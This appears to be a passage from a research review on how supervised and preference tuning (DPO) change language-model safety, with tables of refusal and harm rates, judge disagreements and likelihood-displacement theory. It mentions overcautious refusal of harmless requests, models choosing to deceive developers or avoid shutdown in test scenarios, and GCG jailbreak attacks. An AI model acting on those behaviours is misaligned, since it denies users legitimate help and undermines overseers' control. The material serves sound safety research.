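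They then attacked the resulting models with GCG, an automated search for text that makes a model comply with a harmful request when added to it. Removing the examples cut the attack's success rate by up to 22% compared with training on the full dataset. The benefit held for Qwen, Llama and OLMo models, which kept most of their general ability. Filtering with a language-model judge worked less well, probably because much of the removed material looks harmless, such as failed attempts to run software tools, arithmetic problems told as stories and direct answers to coding requests.

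This experiment concerns supervised fine-tuning rather than preference tuning, so it may help explain how safe Tülu 3's supervised checkpoint was, but it can't explain why safety then fell during DPO. Gradient similarity also worked better on one model than another. Reddy and colleagues took two models that had become broadly harmful after training on insecure computer code and compared that code with closely matched secure code. In a random pair of insecure and secure examples, the insecure one had the higher similarity score about 87% of the time for a Mistral model but only 60% for a Qwen model, where guessing would give 50%.

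### A DPO model below its pretrained version

*Improving LLM Safety and Helpfulness using SFT and DPO* (Pant, 2025) reports a case in which preference tuning left a model less safe than it was after pretraining. Pant trained three copies of OPT-350M, a small model from Meta, on HH-RLHF: one with supervised fine-tuning, one with DPO directly from the pretrained model, and one with both in turn.

For the safety test, Pant randomly drew 50 prompts containing "kill", "murder" or "rape" from the dataset's harmlessness section. Each model wrote up to 50 tokens in reply. A separate reward model scored the replies, and those scoring below −3 counted as harmful. Pant measured helpfulness with a second set of 50 ordinary prompts, counting replies that scored above −2 as helpful.

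| Model | Harmless answers | Mean reward on harmful prompts | Helpful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 42% (21 of 50) | −3.60 | 22% |
| SFT | 48% (24 of 50) | −3.52 | 56% |
| DPO | 36% (18 of 50) | −3.58 | 46% |
| SFT, then DPO | 44% (22 of 50) | −3.68 | 66% |

DPO lowered the harmlessness rate in both comparisons, by 6 points from the pretrained model and by 4 points from the supervised checkpoint. These differences amount to three answers and two. If the samples were independent, the approximate 95% margin of error for the 6-point drop would be

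$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.42\times0.58}{50}+\frac{0.36\times0.64}{50}}\approx0.19,$$

or 19 points either way. The data would then fit anything from a fall of 25 points to a rise of 13.

The samples were not independent, because every model answered the same prompts. Comparing the answers prompt by prompt could narrow the margin of error, but it wouldn't make the difference statistically significant. In the most favourable case, the verdict changed on exactly three prompts, each time from harmless to harmful. If changes in either direction were equally likely, all three would go in the same direction a quarter of the time.

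The result also depends on the threshold for counting an answer as harmless. By mean reward on the harmful prompts, the DPO model (−3.58) did slightly better than the pretrained model (−3.60). The model trained with both methods did worst (−3.68), although it had a higher percentage of harmless answers than the pretrained model. Pant describes the pretrained model as the worst on average, which doesn't match these figures. Pant chose the threshold by inspecting examples and observed that clearly harmful answers scored below −4, so a stricter cut-off would also have been defensible.

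Pant offers several explanations for the DPO model's weak result. Many pairs in HH-RLHF contain two answers that are about equally harmful, which gives DPO little useful signal. The DPO run also made only one pass through the data, compared with two for the supervised run. It used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which saves computing resources by training small added matrices and leaving the original weights unchanged.

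Pant's remaining explanation is that the pretrained model's empty or irrelevant answers distorted its score. But such answers get very low rewards and would count as harmful under the threshold, so they would have made the pretrained model look worse. The reward model's scores reflect the general quality of an answer as well as its harm, and cannot separate them well. The study is too small and its measure too indirect to establish that DPO made OPT-350M less safe.

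### Preference pairs chosen for safety

Two larger studies used PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset with labels that address safety directly, and found large improvements. In *Alignment with Preference Optimization Is All You Need for LLM Safety*, Alami, Almansoori and colleagues (2025) tuned Falcon 11B on 47,077 pairs in which the safer answer was preferred. They tested it on about 14,000 harmful prompts and 31,000 adversarial ones, using Meta's Llama Guard 3 to judge the answers. The share of safe answers rose from 57.64% to 99.90%.

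In this comparison, ordinary DPO raised Falcon's safety score on the plain prompts from 64.42% to 99.30% and cut the success rate of adversarial prompts from 45.60% to 1.04%. The starting model was a supervised checkpoint trained on UltraChat, a general collection of conversations, so these figures don't compare Falcon with its pretrained version. They show that preference tuning can greatly improve a supervised checkpoint when the labels reward safety and the checkpoint has plenty of room to improve.

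Preference tuning with safety labels can still lower a model's safety scores on some kinds of harm. Alami and colleagues tried eleven variants, including ORPO, which combines imitation of the preferred answer with a preference term and uses no reference model. ORPO raised the overall score on the plain prompts slightly, to 66.35%, but the score for self-harm fell from 84.27% to 76.68%, and the scores for hate speech and sexual content also fell.

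The near-perfect scores should be read alongside a measure of over-refusal, which the study didn't include. Scores on tests of general ability changed little for most variants, but these tests contain few prompts that resemble harmful ones, so they can't rule out over-refusal. Competition mathematics scores dropped for most variants, but they started at only about 1%.

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) show in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* that the result depends strongly on the starting checkpoint and the choice of pairs. They first trained Llama-2-7B on the general instructions in Alpaca, then applied DPO or PPO with PKU-SafeRLHF. The preferred answer in each pair was the more helpful one if both were safe, and the safer one otherwise. Rows two to five of the table add one change at a time to the DPO procedure. Helpfulness is a reward score measured relative to a model released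 with the dataset, and higher is better.

| Training | Safe answers | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised checkpoint (Alpaca) | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| DPO from that checkpoint | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO after further SFT on safe answers | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| The same, without pairs of two unsafe answers | 80.8% | 2.46 |
| The same, also without pairs of two safe answers | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| Four rounds of DPO on newly generated answers | 99.9% | −2.96 |
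| PPO from the Alpaca checkpoint | 99.5% | 1.69 |

No version was less safe than the Alpaca checkpoint, but the share of safe answers ranged from 55.4% to 95.8%, even though every version used the same algorithm and the same source of data. The first improvement, a gain of 16 points, came from changing the starting model. Xu and colleagues attribute it to a closer match between the model's own answers and those in the dataset, although some of the gain may have come directly from the extra supervised training.

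Removing pairs in which both answers were unsafe then raised the safety rate by nine points and also improved helpfulness. Removing pairs in which both answers were safe added a further 15 points of safety but greatly reduced helpfulness, because those were the pairs whose labels rewarded helpfulness. Filtering for safety alone can therefore remove most of the data that trains a model to be helpful.

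PPO reached a 99.5% safety rate without the safer checkpoint or the filtering. Xu and colleagues argue that DPO is more likely than PPO to raise the probability of answers absent from the preference data. PPO scores answers the model produces during training and applies its penalty for moving away from the reference model directly to them. Repeated DPO on new answers matched PPO's safety rate, but helpfulness remained lower.

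Both studies differ from Tülu 3 in two ways that could explain the opposite results. Their starting checkpoints gave harmful answers to around half of the test prompts, while Tülu 3's already refused most of them. Their preference labels also rewarded safety, while Tülu 3's did not. Neither study tested preference tuning for helpfulness on a model that was already safe.

### Helpfulness training after safety training

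Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, ran that test on agents, models that act through software tools. The benchmark, ToolEmu, has 144 tasks in which a second language model simulates the tools. Most requests are legitimate but risky to carry out carelessly. Another model scores each attempt from 0 to 3 on safety and separately on helpfulness.

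In one task, a user asks the agent to increase a patient's dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, without saying by how much. Qwen 2.5 7B guessed a dose and overwrote the existing order, scoring 1 for safety and 3 for helpfulness. After safety training, the model asked the user for the dose and scored 3 for safety and 2 for helpfulness. A model can also get full marks on both scales, usually by using its tools to find the missing information before it acts. Refusing outright is typically safe but useless, and for a few tasks, such as sending firefighters to a fire, it may also be unsafe.

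Plaut planned to test whether DPO for helpfulness would erode the safe behaviour of four chat models that their developers had trained for safety: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Mistral NeMo 12B and Phi 4. But all four already behaved unsafely on ToolEmu, typically because they acted at the first opportunity instead of checking, so Plaut trained them for safety first and then for helpfulness.

The preference data came from 3,888 attempts, produced by running 27 models or model versions on every task. Two evaluators, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-5 mini, scored the attempts, and Plaut paired those at the same task whose scores differed by at least 2 points. Each run used half the tasks for training and the other half for testing. The evaluator that supplied the training labels never graded the resulting model, so a model couldn't succeed just by learning one evaluator's quirks. Plaut repeated everything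 with three random splits of the tasks.

The table gives averages over the four models and both evaluators, calculated from Plaut's per-model scores for the setting that allowed larger changes ($\beta=0.05$).

| DPO training | Safety (0–3) | Helpfulness (0–3) |
|---|---|---|
| None (original chat models) | 1.35 | 2.22 |
| Helpfulness only | 1.48 | 2.21 |
| Safety only | 2.39 | 1.48 |
| Safety, then helpfulness | 2.24 | 1.62 |
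| Helpfulness, then safety | 2.13 | 1.58 |
| Both at once | 2.13 | 1.67 |

Plaut measures how much of the safety gain survives with the ratio

$$\text{persistence}=\frac{S_{\text{safety, then helpfulness}}-S_{\text{helpfulness only}}}{S_{\text{safety only}}-S_{\text{helpfulness only}}},$$

where $S$ is the average safety score. A value of 1 means that the later helpfulness training took nothing away, and 0 means that it left the model no safer than helpfulness training alone would have. The figures in the table give $(2.24-1.48)/(2.39-1.48)$, or about 84%. The 95% interval runs from 79% to 90%. With $\beta=0.1$, which holds the model closer to its starting point, the average was again 84%, though individual models ranged from 64% to 105%.

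Helpfulness gains did not last as safety gains did. When safety training came second, only 11% of the difference in helpfulness remained at $\beta=0.05$ and 4% at $\beta=0.1$, neither clearly different from zero. Plaut considered whether DPO's pull towards its reference model could explain why safety lasted. Each stage used the previous stage's model as its reference, so the pull operated in both stages, yet the safety stage changed the models far more.

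Helpfulness training lowered the safety-trained models' safety score from 2.39 to 2.24. This resembles the pattern in Tülu 3, though the drop was small compared with the earlier gain. Helpfulness training didn't lower average safety when applied to the original chat models.

Weak helpfulness training could explain both findings. On the original models, it left average helpfulness at about 2.2, so it may have had little effect on behaviour in general. When it followed safety training, it recovered less than a fifth of the lost helpfulness. Plaut doubts that the helpfulness training was ineffective but has not ruled this out. The experiments also cover only one benchmark, one training algorithm and four fairly small models. Plaut presents the result as evidence about a new setting, not as a contradiction of earlier work in which further training weakened chat models' refusals.

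Across all the training runs, safety and helpfulness moved in opposite directions. Plaut plotted each tuned model's change in safety against its change in helpfulness, and a straight line accounted for 77% of the variation ($R^2=0.77$). Training on both qualities at once, with pairs ranked by the average of the two scores, produced another point near the same line. None of the runs clearly improved one quality without worsening the other.

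The tasks don't require that trade-off. GPT-5.1, one of the models that supplied training examples, scored above 2 on both scales under both evaluators, so the preference data contained attempts that were both safe and helpful. But joint training had only 2,093 pairs under one evaluator and 3,580 under the other, compared with more than 10,000 for each quality alone. Plaut partly compensated by making three passes through the data instead of one. The shortage of pairs may still explain why joint training produced no better balance, but the experiments can't distinguish this explanation from a limitation of DPO or a deeper conflict between the two goals.

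## Whether a pretrained model's score is a fair baseline

A pretrained model can have a low unsafe rate without refusing much, because an answer that makes no sense gives no harmful help. If tuning makes the model coherent, its unsafe rate could rise even though it is no more willing to comply with harmful requests.

Incompetence can hide a pretrained model's tendency to do harm and so raise its safety score. This casts doubt on cases where the pretrained model scored better than the tuned model, as in the comparison with OLMo 3's RL-Zero General. It doesn't weaken the more common finding that tuned models are safer, because a more competent pretrained model would probably have scored even worse.

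### Refusals, misunderstandings and useless answers

Suppose a user asks for a message that would trick a colleague into revealing her password. The table gives three invented answers, with plausible scores under the rubric of StrongREJECT, an automatic grader for harmful answers. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) shows that the grader records whether the model explicitly refused, then rates how convincing and how specific the answer was, each from 1 to 5.

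| Kind of answer | Invented example | Refused? | Convincing | Specific |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | "I can't help you get someone else's password." | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Misunderstanding | "How often should I change my password? How long should it be?" | No | 1 | 1 |
| Too poor to be harmful | "Sure. Write her a message that asks for it and makes her want to reply." | No | 2 | 1 |

The OLMo 3 audit's judge would probably mark all three as safe, while the refusal judge in the Tülu 3 tests would pass only the first. Incompetence therefore makes a pretrained model look safer on tests like the OLMo 3 audit and less safe on tests like Tülu 3's.

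Answers that comply with a harmful request but give no useful help are the hardest of these to score. Under StrongREJECT's instructions, a judge that is unsure should choose the higher score, which favours weak answers. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026) describes such answers as extremely common in small models and nearly impossible to judge, even for people. Its two judges agreed only 84% of the time, so the paper reports both scores.

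A small model's low harm score can still come from real refusals. *LJ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark based on US crimes, checked this for Gemma-2B. The model refused between 62.9% and 92.4% of requests, depending on the attack, and could write detailed instructions when an attack succeeded. But the check counted every answer with the lowest harm score as a refusal, so some of the counted refusals may have been confused answers.

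### How often pretrained models refuse

In a 2024 experiment, three pretrained models (Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B) refused an average of 48% of 100 harmful requests, compared with 90% for their chat versions. Answers counted as refusals only if they opened with a common refusal phrase, such as "I cannot", so most confused answers weren't counted. But LLaMA 1 refused some requests because it didn't understand them or couldn't carry them out.

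Newer models vary widely. In *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?*, Peng, Rong and colleagues (2026) put 200 harmful requests directly to three pretrained models and their instruction-tuned versions.

| Model | Pretrained: refused | Instruction-tuned: refused |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 97.5% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.5% | 96% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 29.5% | 85.5% |

A tuned model that refused 90% of these requests would score below pretrained Qwen but far above the other two. Pretrained Llama 3.1 8B, the starting model for Tülu 3's 8B version, scored 47.5%, while Tülu 3's preference-tuned checkpoint scored 94.4 on HarmBench. The prompts and judges differ, but the gap suggests that the checkpoint remained much safer than the pretrained model on plainly worded requests.

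A refusal rate doesn't show whether the other answers were harmful. In *SafeEvo*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured refusals and harmful answers separately on 159 HarmBench prompts. Pretrained Qwen 2.5 7B refused 61.0% and gave harmful answers to 32.7%, so at least ten of its answers were neither. For pretrained Llama 3 8B, the rates were 55.3% and 48.4%, which total more than 100%, so at least six answers counted as both. This can happen because the refusal check covered only the first 150 characters, and a model can begin with a refusal and then comply.

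These models also refused few of XSTest's harmless prompts (0.8% for Llama and 5.2% for Qwen), which suggests that they were doing more than failing to answer. If confusion had caused their refusals, they should have refused many more harmless prompts. Their judgement was still poor, since they gave harmful answers to more than 60% of XSTest's unsafe prompts.

Second, Yu and colleagues found that they could stop the refusals by switching off a specific set of neurons, less than 1% of the total. This raised Llama's rate of harmful answers from 48.4% to 91.2%, while switching off the same number of random neurons barely changed it (49.1%). So the pretrained model could have given a harmful answer to most of the prompts it had handled safely. For Qwen, the rate rose from 32.7% to 88.7%, but switching off random neurons also raised it to 64.2%, so much of the increase wasn't specific to refusal.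 The judge, Llama Guard 3, labels content as harmful without testing whether the advice would work, so many of the new answers may still have been poor.

### Prompt layout and opening words

A pretrained model's refusal rate also depends heavily on the prompt format. In a follow-up to the 2024 experiment, the older Pythia 12B refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt only labelled the user and the assistant. It refused all of them when the prompt first described a helpful and polite assistant, although many of these refusals were again incompetent.

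Tuned models can also answer off topic when a prompt uses an unfamiliar chat layout. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (Menezes, Cardoso and Porto, 2026) describes a Brazilian Portuguese model with 1.7 billion parameters. When asked about photosynthesis in a chat layout it had never seen, the model answered about a photograph. An answer like that would count as safe on a red-teaming set.

The first few tokens of an answer can also change a pretrained model's safety score. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) studied the pretrained OLMo 3 7B, the model that Latif and colleagues audited. They supplied the opening of each answer and let the model write the rest. On XSTest's 200 unsafe prompts, 42.4% of answers were harmful when they began with "Okay" and a comma, compared with only 0.2% when they began with a full stop, two line breaks and "Okay".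 The second opening led the model to reason about the request first, and in one example it identified the request as illegal. Starting with "I'm sorry" made it refuse harmless requests too, such as how to stop a Python program.

Wang and colleagues traced the link between "Okay" and reasoning to the final part of OLMo 3's pretraining data, where the word opens 83% of the synthetic reasoning examples. When they replaced it with "chicken" and retrained the model, starting an answer with "Chicken" improved its mathematics. They didn't run the same experiment on refusals, so the source of the safety effect is less certain. But the gap between 0.2% and 42.4% appeared without any change to the model's weights, so a single unsafe rate is a weak baseline for a pretrained model.

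### Safety material in pretraining data

Recent pretrained models have often already learned from assistant-style text. Qwen2's developers used earlier Qwen models to write some of its pretraining data and added instruction-following examples. Google filtered Gemma 2's pretraining data to reduce unsafe output. But chatbot text can't be the only source of refusals, because LLaMA 1 learned from web pages collected before ChatGPT's release and still refused about half of the harmful requests in the 2024 experiment.

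Some researchers deliberately add safety examples to pretraining data. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) turns harmful web pages into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a related request. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) adds reflections on safety to pretraining text. Before any fine-tuning, one version of this method cut the attack success rate from 9.89% to 2.92%, and another cut it to 1.01%. Safety-focused models can also become too cautious. *Beyond Safe Data* found that SafeLM, an earlier model with safety material in its pretraining, refused to describe a trip to Japan in a Shakespearean style.

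Pretraining text about how AI systems behave can also affect a model's safety score. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and tested them on scenarios with one acceptable and one misaligned action, such as deceiving developers or avoiding shutdown. Adding synthetic documents about well-behaved AI, about 1% of the training text, cut the rate of misaligned choices from 45% to 9%. After identical supervised fine-tuning and DPO, and with a prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the rates were 34% without the extra documents and 9% with them.

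The model with the extra documents also chose misaligned actions slightly more often after this later training than before it. It therefore scored worse than its pretrained version, although on multiple-choice questions about an AI's own conduct, not on a red-teaming set. Tice and colleagues suggest that the later safety data focused on misuse by users and did little to reinforce what the model had learned about its own conduct.

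### How the end of pretraining affects later tuning

Pretraining data can also change how much safety a model loses later. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) took six copies of a partly trained OLMo 2 model with a billion parameters and trained each on 500 million tokens from a different source, about 1% as much text as the model had already seen. All six then went through the same supervised fine-tuning, which included refusals, and the same DPO on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset.

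One copy of the model finished pretraining on ordinary web text, and another on safety text made up of harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and critiques of them. After supervised fine-tuning, the two were within about a point of each other on refusal, general ability and instruction-following. DPO then reduced their refusals of harmful requests by different amounts, shown here in percentage points and averaged over three training runs.

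| Test | Web text last | Safety text last |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 11.7 | 8.4 |
| BeaverTails | 33.0 | 27.8 |
| XSTest, unsafe prompts | 51.9 | 35.7 |
| Average | 32.2 | 24.0 |

Both models refused many fewer requests than their supervised checkpoints, which is further evidence that preference tuning can undo earlier safety training. The size of the drop depended partly on pretraining, an effect that didn't show up in tests of the supervised checkpoints.

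The order of the material also mattered. Lu and colleagues trained two more copies on the same safety text and filtered web text, but in opposite orders. DPO lowered refusal on AdvBench by 2.6 points when the safety text came last and by 12.7 points when it came first. The protection also shrank with the amount of safety text, from an average of about 9 points when the text amounted to 1% of the earlier training to half a point when it amounted to about 0.01%.

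The loss also occurred without preference data, when Lu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to teach the two models to find greatest common divisors. Both learned the task equally well, but refusal fell by 16.9 points in the web-text model and 6.1 points in the safety-text model. This fits the suggestion from the Tülu 3 experiments that further tuning can weaken refusals even when its labels have nothing to do with safety.

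A model that stops refusing a harmful request doesn't always give a harmful answer. WildGuard's ratings showed at most a weak difference in how much harmful content the two models produced. The safety-text model also refused harmless requests more often, so the safety text seems to have done more to preserve a general tendency to refuse than to preserve an ability to recognise harm.

### A DPO run that left the answers unchanged

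A model can learn its preference pairs almost perfectly without changing what it writes. Menezes and colleagues report this for the first version of Manacá, which they trained with DPO on pairs that ranked a refusal above the model's own harmful answer. By the end of training, the refusal had become more likely relative to the harmful answer in nearly every pair, compared with the reference model. But the model refused none of 16 new harmful requests.

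The training measure was the reward margin, which is $\beta$ times the gap between the two log-ratios in the DPO loss. It has no upper limit, although Menezes and colleagues call their value of 1.03 a perfect margin. With $\beta=0.1$, that margin is a gap of 10.3, so the refusal had become about $e^{10.3}\approx30{,}000$ times more likely relative to the harmful answer. That can still be too little, because a particular refusal that starts out a billion times less likely than a particular harmful answer would still be about 34,000 times less likely after training.

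The refusals themselves became more likely, so this wasn't likelihood displacement. Menezes and colleagues explain that the margin compares two fixed answers, whereas a model writing freely has to choose its first word, and theirs strongly tended to comply. Zero refusals out of 16 doesn't rule out a small improvement, as the 95% interval extends to about 19%. A later DPO attempt with about 28,000 pairs written by others also failed to make the model safe. Supervised training on refusals did work, and the final model refused 97.2% of 218 harmful requests.

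### Judges that fail or disagree

Menezes and colleagues also found that their automatic judge, a Claude model, refused to score two of the six safety questions in a general chat test, whatever answer it was given. The averages therefore covered only four questions, which was not noted in eight earlier sets of results. Their word-matching check for refusals flagged six of the final model's 218 answers as failures to refuse, but when the researchers read them, they found that four were refusals in unexpected wording and only one was harmful.

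Even when a judge works as intended, its instructions can greatly change the results. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) used one Claude model with 12 sets of instructions to score the same answers to 400 HarmBench prompts. All 12 defined harm in the same way, yet the harmful-answer rate for DeepSeek V3 ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. The rate varied most on copyright prompts, which made up a quarter of the set. Zhang had no human labels to check which instructions were most accurate.

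Large differences between models remained after these changes, but models with similar scores often swapped ranks. So the large gap on SORRY-Bench between OLMo 3's pretrained model and its Instruct-DPO checkpoint is much less likely to depend on the judge's wording than the two-point gap between Instruct-SFT and Instruct-DPO.

### Designing a fair comparison

Ideally, researchers would test both models in several prompt layouts. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) tested instruction-tuned models this way before and after they learned to imitate another model. Safety fell in both chat and non-chat layouts, though by different amounts.

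Refusal, harm and competence also need separate scores. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) shows a workable way to do this. It records refusals, grades the remaining answers for harmful content and rates coherence separately. The test should include harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, as XSTest does.

Finally, researchers should compare the models' answers prompt by prompt, because the totals don't show how many answers changed from safe to unsafe or the reverse. In the OLMo 3 audit, DPO raised the number of unsafe answers on SORRY-Bench from 13 to 23. If the original 13 all stayed unsafe, then ten answers changed and all got worse, which would happen by chance about 0.2% of the time. If none of the 13 stayed unsafe, then 23 answers got worse and 13 got better, and chance would produce a difference at least that large about 13% of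 the time. The comparison also needs enough prompts, and Pant's 50 were too few.

| Condition | Comparisons that meet it |
|---|---|
| Several prompt layouts | Tice and colleagues (eight); *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (two) |
| Refusal and harm scored separately | Yu and colleagues; Lu and colleagues; *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, which also scores coherence |
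| Harmless look-alike prompts | Yu and colleagues; Lu and colleagues |
| More than one judge | Latif and colleagues; Lu and colleagues; *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* |
| Paired prompts and intervals | Menezes and colleagues, against other developers' models; Yu and colleagues, between two tuned versions |

None of these studies meets every condition when comparing a pretrained model with a preference-tuned one. Yu and colleagues come closest, because they applied DPO directly to pretrained models, using safety-labelled pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF. (For Mistral they started from an instruction-tuned model, because the pretrained one didn't reliably follow the prompt format.) With ordinary DPO, Llama's harmful-answer rate on HarmBench fell from 50.3% to 17.0%, and its refusal rate on harmless XSTest prompts rose only from 0.8% to 2.8%. Qwen's harmful-answer rate fell from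 34.0% to zero, but its refusal rate on the harmless prompts rose from 5.2% to 34.8%.

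## How the preference loss can shift probability towards harmful answers

DPO can make a model refuse fewer harmful requests even when the training is meant to teach refusal. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) trained two chat models on harmful requests, ranking refusals above answers that complied. The refusal rate of one model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%. The researchers attribute the drop to likelihood displacement, a fall in the preferred answers' probability that the DPO loss allows. They call displacement benign if the probability moves to answers as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse answers, such as harmful help in place of a refusal.

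### A toy example with three words

The numbers in this example are invented for illustration. Suppose a model can reply to a harmful request with only one of three words: No, Never or Yes. A language model turns the text so far into a list of numbers called a hidden embedding. It then multiplies this embedding by each token's output vector to get the token's score, or logit, and converts the logits into probabilities.

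In this example, each output vector is a single number, as is the hidden embedding, which starts at zero. Fixed biases added to the logits set the starting probabilities. No is the preferred response and Never is the rejected one. Moving the hidden embedding along the difference between their output vectors, $2-3=-1$, is the fastest way to raise No's logit relative to Never's. One unit step in that direction has the following effect.

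| Word | Output vector | Probability before | Change in logit | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No (preferred) | 2 | 0.85 | −2 | 0.235 |
| Never (rejected) | 3 | 0.10 | −3 | 0.010 |
| Yes | −2 | 0.05 | +2 | 0.755 |

No has gone from 8.5 to 23 times as likely as Never. With $\beta=0.1$, the DPO loss has fallen from 0.693 to 0.644, which would look like progress in the training record even though the model now usually answers Yes.

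This happens because the output vectors for No and Never point the same way, so moving away from Never also means moving away from No and towards Yes. If the model had been trained to prefer No to Yes instead, a step of the same size would have gone in the opposite direction and given probabilities of 0.757 for No, 0.242 for Never and 0.001 for Yes. No would still have lost a little probability, but to Never, which is also a refusal.

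### Tests with one-word answers

Razin and colleagues tried this on three real models, using prompts that give a statement and ask whether the model would say it. They gave each model brief supervised training on one-word replies, then ran 100 steps of DPO on a single prompt. They repeated this with ten prompts for each pair of preferred and rejected words, and left out runs in which the loss rose at any step. The table shows the largest fall in the preferred word's probability between any two steps, averaged over the remaining runs.

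| Model | Preferred word | Rejected word | Largest fall | Words with a different meaning that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes | No | 0.96 to 0.27 | None |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes | No | 0.99 to 0.77 | None |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | Yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 to 0.03 | None |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

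When the preferred and rejected words were opposites, the probability lost by the preferred word went to its other spellings, such as "yes" in lower case. When the two words had similar meanings, some of that probability went to words with a different or opposite meaning. Earlier studies had attributed displacement to limited model capacity, training with many examples or the supervised stage. But it occurred in these tests with models of up to 8 billion parameters trained on a single example, and it also occurred when Razin and colleagues skipped the supervised stage.

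In these small tests, however, further training corrected the harmful shifts. When OLMo-1B learned to prefer No to Never, the opposite answer, Yes, was among the three tokens that gained the most probability after five steps in all eight stable runs, with an average gain of 0.40. By step 25, almost all the probability had moved to "no" and "No" with a space in front, which the model treats as separate tokens. In the other two models, the preferred word in the similar pair ended up far more likely than at the start.

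### Why similar answers push each other down

A short calculation shows when the preferred answer loses probability. A small training step on the DPO loss moves the model's parameters in the direction $\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$. The preferred answer's log-probability then changes in proportion to

$$\big\|\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\big\|^2-\big\langle\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x),\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big\rangle,$$

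where the angle brackets denote an inner product, which is large when two long vectors point the same way. If the inner product exceeds the first term, the preferred answer becomes less likely. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (2024) calls this dependence gradient entanglement and derives it for a broad family of losses. It explains why the probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers so often rise or fall together.

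Razin and colleagues worked out what this means inside a language model. For one-word answers, they found that the preferred word's log-probability falls faster as the following quantity grows:

$$\langle W_w,W_l\rangle+\sum_{z\neq y_w,y_l}\pi_\theta(z\mid x)\,\langle W_z,\,W_w-W_l\rangle.$$

Here $W_w$, $W_l$ and $W_z$ are the output vectors of the preferred word, the rejected word and any other word $z$. The first part measures how similar the preferred and rejected words are. The second part is large when the output vectors of other likely words point in the direction that training moves the hidden embedding. Those words gain the most probability.

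Other terms push the preferred word up. In the toy example, they initially push No up by 1.5, while its similarity to Never pushes it down by 1.5 and Yes pushes it down by another 0.1, so No loses probability slowly at first. The downward push from Yes grows as Yes becomes more likely, and by the end of the step No's log-probability is falling about 30 times as fast as at the start.

The theory makes a large simplification by treating the hidden embedding of every piece of text as a parameter that training can adjust directly, whereas a real model computes all its embeddings from shared weights. It also describes the change at one instant, under very small training steps, rather than the result of a whole run. The explanation depends on the hidden embedding changing during training. Razin and colleagues prove that if the embedding stayed fixed and training changed only the output vectors,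 a preferred one-word answer could never lose probability.

### A similarity score for longer answers

For answers of more than one token, the hidden embeddings along the way matter as well. Razin and colleagues summarise their effect in the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

$$\mathrm{CHES}_x(y_w,y_l)=\langle H_w,H_l\rangle-\|H_w\|^2,\qquad H_w=\sum_{k=1}^{|y_w|}h_{x,\,y_{w,<k}},\qquad H_l=\sum_{k=1}^{|y_l|}h_{x,\,y_{l,<k}}.$$

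The vector $h_{x,\,y_{w,<k}}$ is the hidden embedding that the model computes from the prompt and the first $k-1$ tokens of the preferred answer, and $|y_w|$ is that answer's length in tokens. A higher score means the model represents the two answers more similarly. The formula has the same form as the gradient condition but uses sums of embeddings instead of gradients.

The score is an approximation even within the theory. The exact result multiplies each pair of embeddings by a coefficient between −2 and 2, and the score sets all the coefficients to 1. In the models and datasets that Razin and colleagues checked, just over 69% of the coefficients were positive on average, so the score gives a substantial minority the wrong sign.

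The score nevertheless predicted displacement well. Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in two general preference datasets, UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm, by score. They took groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking and trained a separate copy of each model on each group. On UltraFeedback, preferred answers lost more probability in groups with higher scores and gained probability in the lowest-scoring group. Neither the number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other nor a simpler comparison of the two final embeddings was a useful predictor.

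The original score also depends on answer length. In current models, nearly all pairs of hidden embeddings have a positive inner product (over 99% for Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback), so a long rejected answer raises the score even if its content is quite different from the preferred answer's. In the highest-scoring answer pairs, the rejected answer was often longer than the preferred one. For their safety experiment, Razin and colleagues therefore used a version of the score that averages the embeddings over each answer instead of summing them.

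### Refusal training that reduced refusals

The safety experiment applied DPO to Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, two chat models that already had some safety training. It measured changes in safety relative to these chat models, not their pretrained versions.

Razin and colleagues took 435 harmful requests from SORRY-Bench and used 85% of them, about 370, for training. Each model wrote two answers to every request. SORRY-Bench's judge labelled each answer as a refusal or not, and a refusal ranked above an answer that complied. If both answers refused or both complied, a general reward model chose between them.

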